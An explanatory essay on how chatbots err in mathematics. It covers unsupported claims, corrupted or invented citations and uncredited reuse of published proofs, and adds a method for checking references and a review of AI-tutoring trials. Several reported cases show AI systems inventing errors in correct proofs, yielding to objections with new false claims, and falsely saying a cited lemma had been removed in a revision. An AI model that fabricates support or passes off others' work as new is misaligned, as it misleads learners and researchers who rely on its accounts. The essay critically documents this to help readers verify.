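A chatbot can also assert a difficult claim without citing anything. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for Questions 1, 2 and 5 of the first batch. A program matched 16 of the proofs' 22 references on arXiv and left six undecided, and the audit confirmed none as fabricated. But when they read the proofs by hand, they found that every one depended on at least one nontrivial claim without proper justification.

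One of these claims came from an answer to Hairer's Question 1. A random field is roughly a box with a randomly chosen number at every point, like the temperatures in a room. The real objects are too irregular to have a value at each point. A "measure" here is a probability distribution over these fields. The simplest, the free field, describes particles that do not interact. The phi-four measure adds an interaction through a term containing the fourth power of the field.

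Two measures are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero. A fair die and a loaded die are equivalent if the loaded one can still land on every face, but not if it can never land on six.

Hairer asked whether the three-dimensional phi-four measure stays equivalent to the original when one adds a fixed smooth function to every field. The free field has this property. Gemini wrote that the phi-four measure is equivalent to the free field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". If that were so, the answer would follow in one line, with ~ for "is equivalent to":

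shifted phi-four ~ shifted free field ~ free field ~ phi-four.

Each step in this argument would be sound if the premise were true. The premise is true in two dimensions but false in three, where some event is certain under one measure and has probability zero under the other. The right answer to Hairer's question is also no. Gemini gave no source for the premise, so somebody could have checked every reference in the proof without finding the error.

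None of the eight proofs was correct, so the audit was bound to find a bad step in each. The more informative finding is that most of the bad steps were unsupported claims or misapplied theorems, not invented references. This finding rests on only eight proofs, three questions and one reader's judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an older and weaker model than those in the First Proof tests, but Hairer saw the same false premise in those tests, so stronger models made this mistake too.

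The audit confirmed no reference as fabricated, but it could have missed some, because its matching program accepted a reference if just one author's surname appeared in a search result or if the titles shared at least half their words. In one case it matched a real reference to an unrelated paper on gravitational waves. It also accepted "The slice filtration and RO(G)-graded stable stems", supposedly a 2017 article by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee treat this as a real paper with the wrong initials for Ravenel. But the three topologists' well-known *Annals* article appeared in 2016 under the title "On the nonexistence of elements of Kervaire invariant one". Gemini's reference is at best badly corrupted, and it may be a fabrication that the audit missed.

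Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used a program to search for phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", and a second model to judge whether each sentence containing one needed a proof. This method caught a bad claim in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had applied a known result or formula outside its proper setting without using any such phrase.

Referees in the second batch described the same habit in stronger systems, which often proved routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. In Problem 8, ChatGPT spent a long time on easy material, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph about standard arguments. That paragraph cited several important books and papers, but none was relevant to the claim. Readers may find such a list more convincing than no list, particularly if they recognize the titles.

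### Correct proofs without their sources

A correct proof can still fail to say where its ideas come from. Three of the solutions to Schwartz's Möbius band problem closely followed Schwartz's published proof without crediting it for the argument. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, as saying, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." ProofCouncil reused the paper's terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even its labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. The Los Angeles harness cited two other works on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background for a different part of the argument.

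It is often less clear whether a model has copied. For Problem 1, referees objected that two solutions failed to cite Dan Turetsky, whose work contains similar arguments. They could not be sure that the systems had drawn on that work, but thought it reasonably likely, partly because the title of one of Turetsky's papers shares keywords with the problem. In a solution to Problem 9, ProofCouncil listed the right papers at the end but never cited them in the text. It also called some of their results "standard", although those results were recent. The referees found the proof harder to check as a result.

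Citations had improved by October 2026, when referees for First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, now with Astra as a base model, solved nine and cited adequately in seven. So at least three of Astra's correct solutions and at least two of ProofCouncil's had inadequate citations. Both systems could search the web (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

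These counts are for whole solutions, so they don't give error rates for individual references. One serious omission might be enough to make a solution's citations inadequate. Jiang and colleagues also warn against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. By First Proof's own assessment, leading models now cite the literature substantially better than before, though gaps remain.

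Missing credit had already caused a public dispute that summer. In early August, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved or made progress on ten open problems. One result improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller, of Yeshiva University, and a collaborator, but presents it as new. Miller said that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised the paper and that the omissions looked systematic.

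Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, had a narrower complaint about another of the ten results, whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but the press release had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected that wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company also planned small updates to the paper.

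The article does not establish whether Astra had Miller's paper in its training text, found it by searching, or arrived at the argument independently. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a range from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research, and notes that it can be hard to judge where an AI proof falls in that range. But even an independent rediscovery should cite the earlier paper once someone has pointed it out.

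For somebody learning the subject, a missing source is mostly a practical loss. An earlier paper may explain the idea at greater length, apply it to easier cases, or use the name other people know it by. Tammy Kolda, who posed Question 10 in the first batch, received an AI solution that was correct and needed less computation than Kolda's own, but did not properly cite its sources. Kolda knew that models often reproduce existing work, so she searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in a paper from 2016. A beginner who has just met the idea probably wouldn't think of those search terms.

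Knowing the name of a problem can matter as much as knowing the name of a paper. In Problem 3, about the random weights, ProofCouncil proved the inequality for several families of p, including one that seems to be new. Its main tool was a special case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, but it did not recognize this. If it had, it could have found a theorem by Alexey Pokrovskiy that settles every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A student reading ProofCouncil's solution would not learn that the conjecture exists or that people have worked on it for almost 40 years.

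## How can a reader check a mathematical reference?

A reader can check a reference in six steps. The first takes about a minute and the fifth can take days, so it makes sense to do them in order and stop if the reference fails one. It helps to first ask the chatbot for the full reference, a theorem number or page, and the exact wording of the result, because without these the reader has little to compare with the source.

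An and colleagues built a similar routine into QED, where one model writes a proof and another checks every citation in it. The last column of the table lists QED's five checks.

| Step | Error it catches | What it misses | QED's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the work in zbMATH Open, MathSciNet, arXiv or on the publisher's site | Fabricated reference | Every error about a work that exists | The web address opens |
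| 2. Compare authors, title and year | Corrupted reference | A result that is not in the work | Title and authors match |
| 3. Open the work at the locator | Wrong locator | A statement that only resembles the claimed one | The exact statement is at the given place |
| 4. Compare the statement word for word | Misattributed result | Conditions that appear elsewhere in the work | The wording matches the source |
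| 5. Check each hypothesis against the use | Misapplied theorem | A theorem that is false in the source | The proof applies the result correctly, with all conditions met |
| 6. Look for corrections and later versions | Known errors and changed numbering | Errors that nobody has reported | None |

### Finding the right work

A reader can start by searching for the exact title. If nothing appears, the book may still exist, because an exact search can miss a real book when one word of the title is wrong. The reader can then try the author's surname with one or two unusual words from the title. MathSciNet omits most elementary books, so the publisher's site or a library catalogue is a better place to look for a first textbook.

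A reader has to check that the title on the page the DOI opens matches the title in the reference, because a working DOI may lead to an unrelated article. In Linardon and colleagues' test, most of the DOIs on fabricated references did so. Web search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested with search gave the right DOI for 75.5% of references and no DOI for 16%. For the rest, roughly one in twelve references, the DOI was wrong or belonged to another version.

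A Google Scholar entry without a text or publisher's record is not enough either, because Google Scholar can create an entry for a nonexistent work that other papers cite. The citing authors may never have looked for the work. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 41.5% of the authors among them admitted pasting BibTeX entries into their papers without checking them.

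Once the reader has found the right record, copying every detail from it is safest. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models named a real indexed paper in more than 40% of responses but were poor at attributing authors. It recommends taking the full record from a database instead of letting the model complete it. Rao and Callison-Burch tried something similar by having models revise BibTeX entries against database records, and the share of fully correct entries rose from about half to 78.3%.

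### Reading the statement

If the cited page or number leads to the wrong theorem, the right one may be a page away or have that number in another version of the paper. Searching a PDF for a few plain words from the theorem's statement usually works better than searching for a formula.

The fourth step needs slow reading, because words such as "every" and "almost every" matter, as do constants, dimensions and strict inequalities. The reader should also check the start of the section or chapter, where authors often state assumptions that apply to everything after them, such as "all rings are commutative".

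The same term can have different definitions. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* how Aletheia worked on the Erdős problems without the website's definitions. Aletheia often used another valid meaning of a technical term, for example by confusing two operations that are both called convolution.

For the fifth step, one can list the theorem's hypotheses and write beside each the line of the argument that guarantees it. QED does much the same by making each condition of a cited theorem a separate goal to prove. Suppose a proof uses the dominated convergence theorem to exchange a limit and an integral for the functions fₙ, where fₙ equals n between 0 and 1/n and zero elsewhere. The theorem requires a single function with a finite integral that bounds every fₙ. Each fₙ has integral 1, but the sequence tends to 0 at every point, and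 the integral of 0 is 0. No such bounding function exists, so no line of the argument can guarantee that hypothesis.

### Corrections and later versions

The sixth step is often quick, and anyone planning to rely heavily on a theorem might do it earlier. A paper's arXiv page lists all its versions, sometimes with a note on what changed. Journals publish corrections as separate short articles, and authors may post them on their own websites, as with the warning on Voevodsky's publications page.

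A perfect match with the source doesn't help if the source is wrong. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős Problem 75 as stated on the website, which had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that his wording in that paper did not express the problem he intended.

### Example: a claim credited to Galambos

Aletheia also provides a good example for the whole procedure. Feng and colleagues print part of its answer to a question about the divisors of whole numbers. The answer relies on "a classical result by Galambos (1976)" about the distinct prime factors p₁ < p₂ < p₃ < … of a number. For almost all integers, Aletheia wrote,

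pₖ > p₁p₂⋯pₖ₋₁ for every k > k₀,

where k₀ is a fixed whole number. "Almost all" means that the share of integers up to x with this property approaches 100% as x grows. The number 1,806 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 43 has the property, because 7 is greater than 2 × 3 and 43 is greater than 2 × 3 × 7.

The reference passes the first step. The publisher's site lists *The sequences of prime divisors of integers*, by Galambos (1976), in volume 31 of *Acta Arithmetica*. A French catalogue's entry for Galambos adds the page numbers, 213 to 218. A reader without access to MathSciNet can still see that it lists the paper, because the American Mathematical Society's web page for a follow-up by De Koninck and Galambos (1987), *The intermediate prime divisors of integers*, gives the earlier paper's MathSciNet number in its references.

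The reader finds no error at the second step, because Aletheia gave the right author, title and year. Aletheia gave no theorem number, so the reader has to look through all six pages for the third step.

De Koninck and Kátai (2022), in *On the consecutive prime divisors of an integer*, summarise two theorems from the paper:

- The first concerns the prime factor m places below the largest, where m grows with x but more slowly than log log x. For almost all integers up to x, the logarithm of this factor is between e^(−(1+ε)m) log x and e^(−(1−ε)m) log x, however small one chooses ε.
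- The second concerns two neighbouring prime factors, pₖ and pₖ₊₁, where k grows with x but stays below (1 − ε) log log x. For any fixed z > 1, the share of integers up to x with pₖ₊₁ < pₖ^z approaches 1 − 1/z. With z = 2, for example, the next prime factor is smaller than the square of the previous one for about half of all integers.

The reference fails at the fourth step because neither theorem compares a prime factor with the product of all the smaller ones. The first holds for almost all integers but only describes the size of a factor, and the second gives a share such as one half. Feng and colleagues also report that Galambos's paper does not contain the claimed result.

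In this case the reader can also show that the claim is false. If k₀ is 2, every multiple of 30 violates it, since 5 is less than 2 × 3. One integer in 30 is a multiple of 30, so the claim cannot hold for almost all integers. For a larger k₀, the multiples of the product of the first k₀ + 1 primes violate it in the same way. These multiples quickly become rare as k₀ grows, and for k₀ = 10 they are about one integer in 200 billion, which might suggest that the claim is nearly right.

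A theorem in De Koninck and Kátai's paper shows that it is not. Take three consecutive prime factors p < q < r of a number. Their Theorem 5 implies that for almost all integers, about one sixth of the prime factors begin such a triple with log p > ½ log q and log q > ⅔ log r. For each of these triples,

log r < 1½ log q < log q + log p,

so r is less than pq, and therefore less than the product of all the smaller prime factors. Typical integers have more and more prime factors as they get larger, so this happens beyond any fixed position. The claim is false for almost all integers, even though Aletheia presented it as true for almost all of them.

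Aletheia may have treated a typical size as exact. According to *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later* (2019), a free survey, the kth prime factor of almost all integers is about e^(e^k). If the logarithms of the prime factors were exactly e, e², e³ and so on, the earlier ones would always add up to less than 59% of the next, and the claim would hold. But actual prime factors vary around these sizes, and three of them are often close enough together to break the inequality.

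De Koninck and Kátai's paper also shows why a reader should note the version. The free copy on De Koninck's website is dated 8 January 2022, and the two also published the paper in a journal. Their next paper, *Consecutive neighbour spacings between the prime divisors of an integer* (De Koninck and Kátai, 2022), restates Theorem 1 of the first as Theorem A, so a reader who had noted only "De Koninck and Kátai 2022, Theorem 1" might look for it in the second paper.

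### If the work is closed or too hard

The introduction to a later paper, like De Koninck and Kátai's, often summarises earlier results in a few lines. If two such summaries agree, they are stronger evidence when different people wrote them. De Koninck and Kátai describe Galambos's theorems the same way in both of their papers, which counts as only one account.

zbMATH Open is free and may have a review that states the main theorem. If the review doesn't mention the result, that is weak evidence against the reference, since reviewers don't mention every lemma or remark, as the case of Erdős Problem 1043 showed.

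For a standard result, a textbook is usually the best substitute, because it may give an easier proof and define its terms. But it may use stronger hypotheses than the original paper, so the reader has to repeat the fifth step with the textbook's version.

If all this fails, a question-and-answer site can help. Mathematics Stack Exchange takes questions at every level, while MathOverflow is for research-level mathematics. A good question includes the exact statement, the reference and what the reader has already checked. For the Galambos claim, someone might quickly reply with the multiples of 30, which a beginner could verify. If a chatbot says that the question has already been answered on such a site, the reader should open the page, because GPT-5 once cited a nonexistent Stack Exchange post in support of a false claim.

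### Why QED's checker does not see the reasoning

In QED, the checking model receives only the problem and the finished proof, without the other model's reasoning or earlier attempts. An and colleagues found that a model that writes and checks a proof in the same session tends to accept its own arguments, including wrong ones. The explanation that led it to a false lemma is still in its context and makes the lemma look reasonable.

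Feng and colleagues similarly found that Aletheia detected more flaws when it checked the final answer separately from the reasoning behind it. They suggest two possible causes: training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, and a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

Separate sessions don't remove all the bias. In An and colleagues' first attempts, the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and it still missed subtle flaws, apparently because it reasoned the same way both times. The finished system did better. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17 that it accepted.

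That result is encouraging, but with no errors in 17 cases, the true rate of wrongly accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't show how well the checker handles individual citations, because the count is of whole proofs. Nor do An and colleagues report how many correct proofs the checker rejected.

To check a reference, a learner can open a new chat and paste in only the claimed theorem, the relevant pages of the source and the step that uses the theorem. It is also better to ask one question at a time, because An and colleagues found that a model told to check everything at once missed important problems. QED therefore checks citations and the overall structure first, and checks the logic line by line only if they pass.

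### Asking chatbots to check

The easiest shortcut is to ask the chatbot again or ask another one. Naser found that agreement is a useful first filter, but it shows only that the work probably exists. For example, several chatbots could correctly agree that Galambos's paper exists, even though it does not contain the claim.

Agreement between models about a paper's content is weaker evidence, because they may make the same kind of mistake. Two systems did so with the missing lemmas in First Proof's problem about random weights.

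Uploading the PDF should help more, since the model can then read the text instead of relying on memory. But no published test seems to measure how much this helps with checking mathematical citations. Henkel's experience with uploaded documents was mixed, so if a chatbot says that a paper doesn't contain a result, the reader should still search the paper for it.

The reader can also ask the chatbot for an exact quotation with a page number. Again, there seems to be no measurement of how often chatbots get these right, but the reader can easily check a quotation by searching the PDF for five or six consecutive words from it. If they don't appear, the quotation may be invented, or the PDF may be a scan whose text the computer has misread. A correct quotation can still mislead if it leaves out an assumption from an earlier page, so it replaces only part of the fourth step.

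### Automatic checkers

Several programs look up references automatically. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool that accepts a single reference or a whole list. The tool first searches Crossref, a register of more than 140 million works with DOIs. If it finds no good match there, it searches other large databases and compares their author lists.

The tool scores each match from 0 to 100. If the title is close but some authors don't match, it calculates

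confidence = title score − ½ × (100 − author score).

In the invented example of Ida Lindqvist's textbook, suppose a chatbot gave the right title but named the author "Lindgren". The title would score 100 and the author 0, for a confidence of 50 before further deductions for the wrong name. The book exists in this example, so a low score is a reason to look more closely, not proof that the reference is fabricated. Different English spellings of a Russian name could also lower the score of a real book.

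Abbonato reports no test of CheckIfExist's accuracy and no rate of false alarms. None of the tool's three databases specialises in mathematics, and Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, all of which mathematicians often cite. A reader should therefore look in zbMATH Open before rejecting a reference that CheckIfExist cannot find. The tool also doesn't check what a paper contains, so a reference to Galambos's paper, which has a DOI, would probably pass.

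Xu and colleagues measured false alarms for their own checker in computer science. It compares only titles, so a reference with the right title and the wrong authors passes. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references in published papers. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found 739 definitely invalid, so up to seven in ten of the warnings were false alarms.

False alarms would make up a much smaller share of the warnings for a chatbot's list. Only about one in 3,000 of the published references was invalid, so even with a tiny error rate on real references, the checker raised more false alarms than correct warnings. If a chatbot gave 100 references, 15 of them fabricated, and the checker caught all 15, it would probably flag none of the 85 real works at the error rate in Xu and colleagues' data. But if its databases lacked a tenth of the real works, as might happen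 with older mathematics, it would flag eight or nine of them, and over a third of its warnings would be wrong.

Naser tried a program that judges a reference by its text, without looking it up. Given one verified and one unverified reference from a language model whose references were not in its training data, the program would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. That might help an editor decide which of a thousand references to check first, but a learner with ten references can search for all of them.

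### What a Lean proof settles

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, and the reader doesn't need to trust a citation to know that the statement is true. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, but Lean then marks the result as unfinished. Jiang and colleagues mention a system that formalised seven theorems related to Erdős problems without such gaps.

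An author may also assume a cited theorem instead of proving it in Lean, in which case the result is only as reliable as that theorem. The assumption might appear in the statement, or the author might add it as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so a reader can find any extra ones.

Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, gives an example from Erdős Problem 728. In an early version, the question was whether, for all positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a and b greater than εn and a + b greater than n + C log n.

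The source had left out an upper limit on a + b and the condition that ε must be small. Without them, one can take a = b = n for any ε below 1. Both products become n! × n!, and 2n is greater than n + C log n once n is large enough. This argument would pass Lean's check, but it does not address the difficulty Erdős had in mind. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ is greater than C, which rules out this solution for large n.

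Such issues were common in Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems. Of the 200 answers that Feng and colleagues could clearly grade, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Aletheia wrote these proofs in ordinary language, but translating them into Lean would not have made them answer the intended question.

A Lean proof also doesn't show who proved a theorem first. Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding out whether the solutions were already in print and whether they addressed the intended problems. During that search, the number of apparently new solutions found by Aletheia alone fell from nine to five. For example, a passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, although its writers seemed unaware of this. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 728 appears to draw on earlier work by Carl Pomerance,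 but a Lean version would include a credit to him only if someone added it.

For the same reason, Lean can't confirm that a cited paper contains a result. It could check a short disproof of the claim about prime factors, using multiples of 30 and their larger analogues, but someone would still have to read Galambos's six pages to find out whether they contain the claim.

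## What does this mean for learning advanced mathematics alone?

Checking a reference takes some of the knowledge the learner is trying to gain. A number theorist who read Aletheia's claim about prime factors would probably think of the multiples of 30 within minutes and discard the claim. Someone new to the subject might spend a day failing to find the theorem in Galambos's paper, and another day wondering whether they had missed it. Or they might believe the claim and use it. These times are guesses, since nobody seems to have timed experts and beginners on such a task, but the gap is surely large.

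Anyone can look up a title in zbMATH Open, but other checks are harder for a beginner. Deciding whether a theorem's hypotheses hold, for example, takes familiarity with the subject. Beginners also know few names and results, so little looks odd to them. This may be one reason invented references are more common in papers by less experienced authors.

Accepting a false theorem can make later material harder to understand. In *ChatGPT and AI Enhancing Undergrad Math*, Matthias Kawski describes how ChatGPT in 2025 gave a confident proof that every continuous function extends continuously to the closure of its domain, meaning the domain with any missing edge points added. The function 1/x, for x greater than 0 and up to 1, is a counterexample because its values grow without limit near 0, so no value at 0 makes it continuous there. Kawski, who teaches at Arizona State University, uses the false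 statement to motivate uniform continuity, a stronger condition under which the extension does exist. A student who believed ChatGPT's proof would not see why this stronger condition was needed.

### The case for caution

Jon Sterling, who teaches mathematics, worries more about students who try to learn from ChatGPT than about those who cheat with it. In a post that was online by March 2025, Sterling imagines a student who cannot follow a proof from a lecture, asks ChatGPT to go through it again, and then asks about each step. Sterling tried this with a basic result in number theory and got five false leads, each resting on a plausible but false claim. Whenever Sterling objected, ChatGPT agreed, said the overall strategy still worked, and produced more false claims. Sterling could spot these claims quickly but thought students probably would not, and would reuse them in their own proofs.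 The post does not name the theorem or the model, so nobody can repeat the test.

In January 2026, the set theorist Asaf Karagila tried the opposite by questioning a correct proof. In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, he describes giving the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 a link to a paper he wrote with Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut, and asking where the mistake was in its "incorrect proof" of a theorem. The paper had already stood up to scrutiny, and a journal had accepted it.

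ChatGPT supplied a mistake anyway. It first described a step that is not in the proof, in which two kinds of very large infinite number have the same smallest member in a certain model of set theory. The usual axioms hold in that model and rule this out. When Karagila pointed out that the proof works differently, ChatGPT agreed but claimed that the mistake was elsewhere. It then defended the new claim against every definition and theorem that Karagila cited, until the free allowance ran out. On another day, in a chat without access to the first one, Karagila asked for an analysis without hinting at an error. ChatGPT did a passable job and found that the proof seemed to hold up.

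Google's Gemini did better in one mode, but its "Pro" mode claimed to find an error in Lemma 3.2, which does not exist in the paper. When Karagila pointed this out, Gemini answered that a revision had removed the lemma. An author would know this was false, but a student might go looking for the earlier version. The test covers only one paper and a handful of conversations, but it shows that a chatbot can convince a reader that a correct proof is wrong, as well as that a false one is right.

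The University of Cambridge reports that Andreas Stylianides, a professor of mathematics education there, and Nadav Marco asked ChatGPT-4 how to double the area of a square, a problem Socrates discusses in one of Plato's dialogues. They then asked it how to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. ChatGPT correctly observed that the rectangle's diagonal doesn't help, but wrongly concluded that no geometrical solution exists. One can draw a square on each side of the rectangle and use the diagonals of those squares as the new sides. Each new side is √2 times as long as the original, so the area doubles.

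Stylianides concludes that students cannot trust ChatGPT's proofs to be valid the way they can trust those in reputable textbooks, and that courses should teach students to evaluate ChatGPT's proofs. One conversation with an old model is weak evidence of how often the errors occur, but the comparison with textbooks doesn't depend on the rate. A standard textbook has had thousands of readers, some of whom reported its mistakes, while a chatbot's explanation usually has one reader, who asked because they did not understand.

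The models have improved much since these tests. Karagila's closing remark, that nobody had obtained serious results by asking ChatGPT to prove something from scratch, is already out of date. In *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician* (2026), Robert Lipshitz reports that when he argued with Claude about plus and minus signs in his papers, Claude was nearly always right. But if a chatbot is usually right, most of a beginner's objections will be wrong, which makes it harder for the beginner to insist on the few that are correct.

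### The case for asking anyway

Without a chatbot, someone studying alone often has nobody to ask. *Learning math with LLMs*, an essay by Shawn Hu, compares chatbots to the private tutors of aristocrats and argues that a motivated person can now learn new mathematics far more easily. A chatbot doesn't tire of confused questions, whereas experts on question-and-answer sites expect well-posed ones. It can also help a reader who has a clear concept in mind but doesn't know its name. Hu recalls that not knowing the name sometimes ended a line of enquiry.

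Help with vocabulary is also easy to verify. A reader who is told that a concept is called a "harmonic function" can look up the term in a textbook's index and compare the definition, losing only a few minutes if the name is wrong.

*Thoughts on Learning from LLMs*, by the mathematician Julian Gould, similarly praises chatbots for working out what an imperfect question means and filling the gap in understanding behind it. Seewoo Lee, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, writes in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that he uses ChatGPT almost every day to search the literature, including papers in Russian and Chinese that he cannot read directly. Jean-Baptiste Vienney wrote on a category theory forum, archived as *Category Theory* (2026), that ChatGPT could help with concepts and references but invented a great deal.

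Hu adds that the risks are easiest to manage for adults who already know a bit about their topic or are used to learning. Hu also knows of few clear examples of people who have given themselves a first-rate education this way. So even this enthusiastic account gives complete beginners little reason for confidence.

Access also depends on money. Lee describes a fairly large gap between free models and those that cost $200 a month. Cheaper or faster modes can fail on quite elementary proofs. The mathematician Vince Vatter gives the example of asking GPT-5 Instant to prove that among any n + 1 of the whole numbers from 1 to 2n + 1, two have no common factor above 1. One can prove this by forming the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, leaving 2n + 1 by itself. If both numbers of a pair are chosen, they are consecutive and have no common factor above 1. Otherwise the choice contains 2n + 1 and one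 number from every pair, including 1 or 2. Since 2n + 1 is odd, it shares no factor above 1 with either. In dozens of tries, GPT-5 Instant never completed the last step. The gap is small, and a reader who needed to ask for the proof may not notice it.

### What the trials measured

A chatbot can give correct answers without helping anyone learn. Several randomised trials have tested whether chatbots improve learning, and the results depend heavily on how the chatbot was set up.

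In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that once GPT Base was taken away, pupils who had used it scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss. The researchers think pupils with GPT Base had used it as a "crutch" during practice.

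*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a much more favourable result in university physics. In two consecutive weeks, 194 Harvard undergraduates studied surface tension and fluid flow, one topic in a class with experienced instructors and the other with an AI tutor. They learned more with the tutor and in less time, and the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that they learned more than twice as much. But according to KQED, Kestin had given the tutor the feedback notes prepared for the class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Someone teaching themselves functional analysis has no such notes to give a chatbot.

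The trial closest to advanced mathematics took place in a proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) followed 153 students. They randomly assigned 75 to receive two AI tools after the first midterm exam and the other 78 to receive them after the second. One tool was a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to give hints and avoid complete proofs. The other commented on a proof the student had already written, and had the instructor's solution for comparison.

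Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points but did not significantly change scores on the next exam, which students took without AI. After adjustment for first-midterm scores, the early group scored 2.47 points lower on that exam (95% confidence interval: 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher). This result is consistent with a moderate loss or no effect, but hardly with a useful gain. Students could use other resources for homework, so some in the waiting group may have used ordinary ChatGPT.

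Once everyone had access, every 100 additional chatbot messages were associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm, after the researchers controlled for earlier marks and self-confidence. They found no such link for the tool that commented on students' own proofs. They recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor.

That recommendation goes further than the evidence. Students chose how many messages to send, and less confident students sent more. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), the team's earlier report on the same trial, warned that struggling students may both ask more and score lower, whatever the chatbot does. The trial also never assigned the chatbot without the other tool, so it cannot separate their effects.

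Two of the conversations they print show how a hint can mislead. In one, a student wanted a number x that leaves remainder a on division by n and remainder b on division by m. The student had been given r and s such that mr leaves remainder 1 on division by n, and ns leaves remainder 1 on division by m. The solution is x = amr + bns, but the chatbot swapped r and s. It invited the student to check the formula, but the student asked for the next step instead. A small example would have exposed the error. With m = 3, n = 7, r = 5, s = 1, a = 1 and b = 2, the correct formula gives 29. The chatbot's formula gives 73, which leaves remainders 3 and 1 on division by 7 and 3, instead of 1 and 2.

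In the other conversation, a student was counting five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The student had chosen three different ranks for the other cards and asked why this did not give the accepted answer. The method leaves out hands such as two jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot answered that the method might count some hands more than once. But the method gives 84,480 hands and the accepted answer is 103,776, so the totals alone show that it misses some.

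Ordinary chatbots can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, with or without AI. Those allowed to use AI, mostly GPT-4o, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who mainly asked for explanations and faded among those who had the chatbot write for them. But students chose how to use it, and only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them.

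These trials don't settle how well chatbots work for someone studying graduate mathematics alone. A teacher or researcher chose the material, the tests came within weeks, and nobody had to find a reference or decide what to study next. Chatbot errors were probably also rarer than they would be in a specialised subject. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, reviewers found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages that an AI tutor drafted. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors, but on the GRE, an admissions test whose quantitative part covers school mathematics. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the instructors built the chatbots for their own courses.

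The Turkish and Carnegie Mellon trials also used old models. A current model would make fewer mistakes like the swapped r and s, which should make its explanations more useful. But students might still lean on it. The "crutch" explanation could hold even if the model made no mistakes, since pupils who copy correct solutions get just as little practice.

### Do learners notice false references and proofs?

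Nobody appears to have tested how often mathematics learners notice an invented reference. The nearest evidence is University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, which describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and had to verify every reference. A librarian had warned them about false references and shown them how to check. Of 456 chatbot references, 47% had at least one invented element, typically the year, volume or issue, so many were corrupted rather than fabricated. Students often spent more than an hour checking, yet 49% of their reports contained fabricated references in the final essay.

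Students may have missed far fewer than half of the false references. If each essay had begun with ten, and students had independently caught each with a probability of about 93%, roughly half of the essays would still contain at least one. The library acknowledges that some students may also have run out of time or not bothered to check. Still, the result shows that a warning and a lesson in checking were not enough. Only 58% of the references that students confirmed as real were relevant to the essay.

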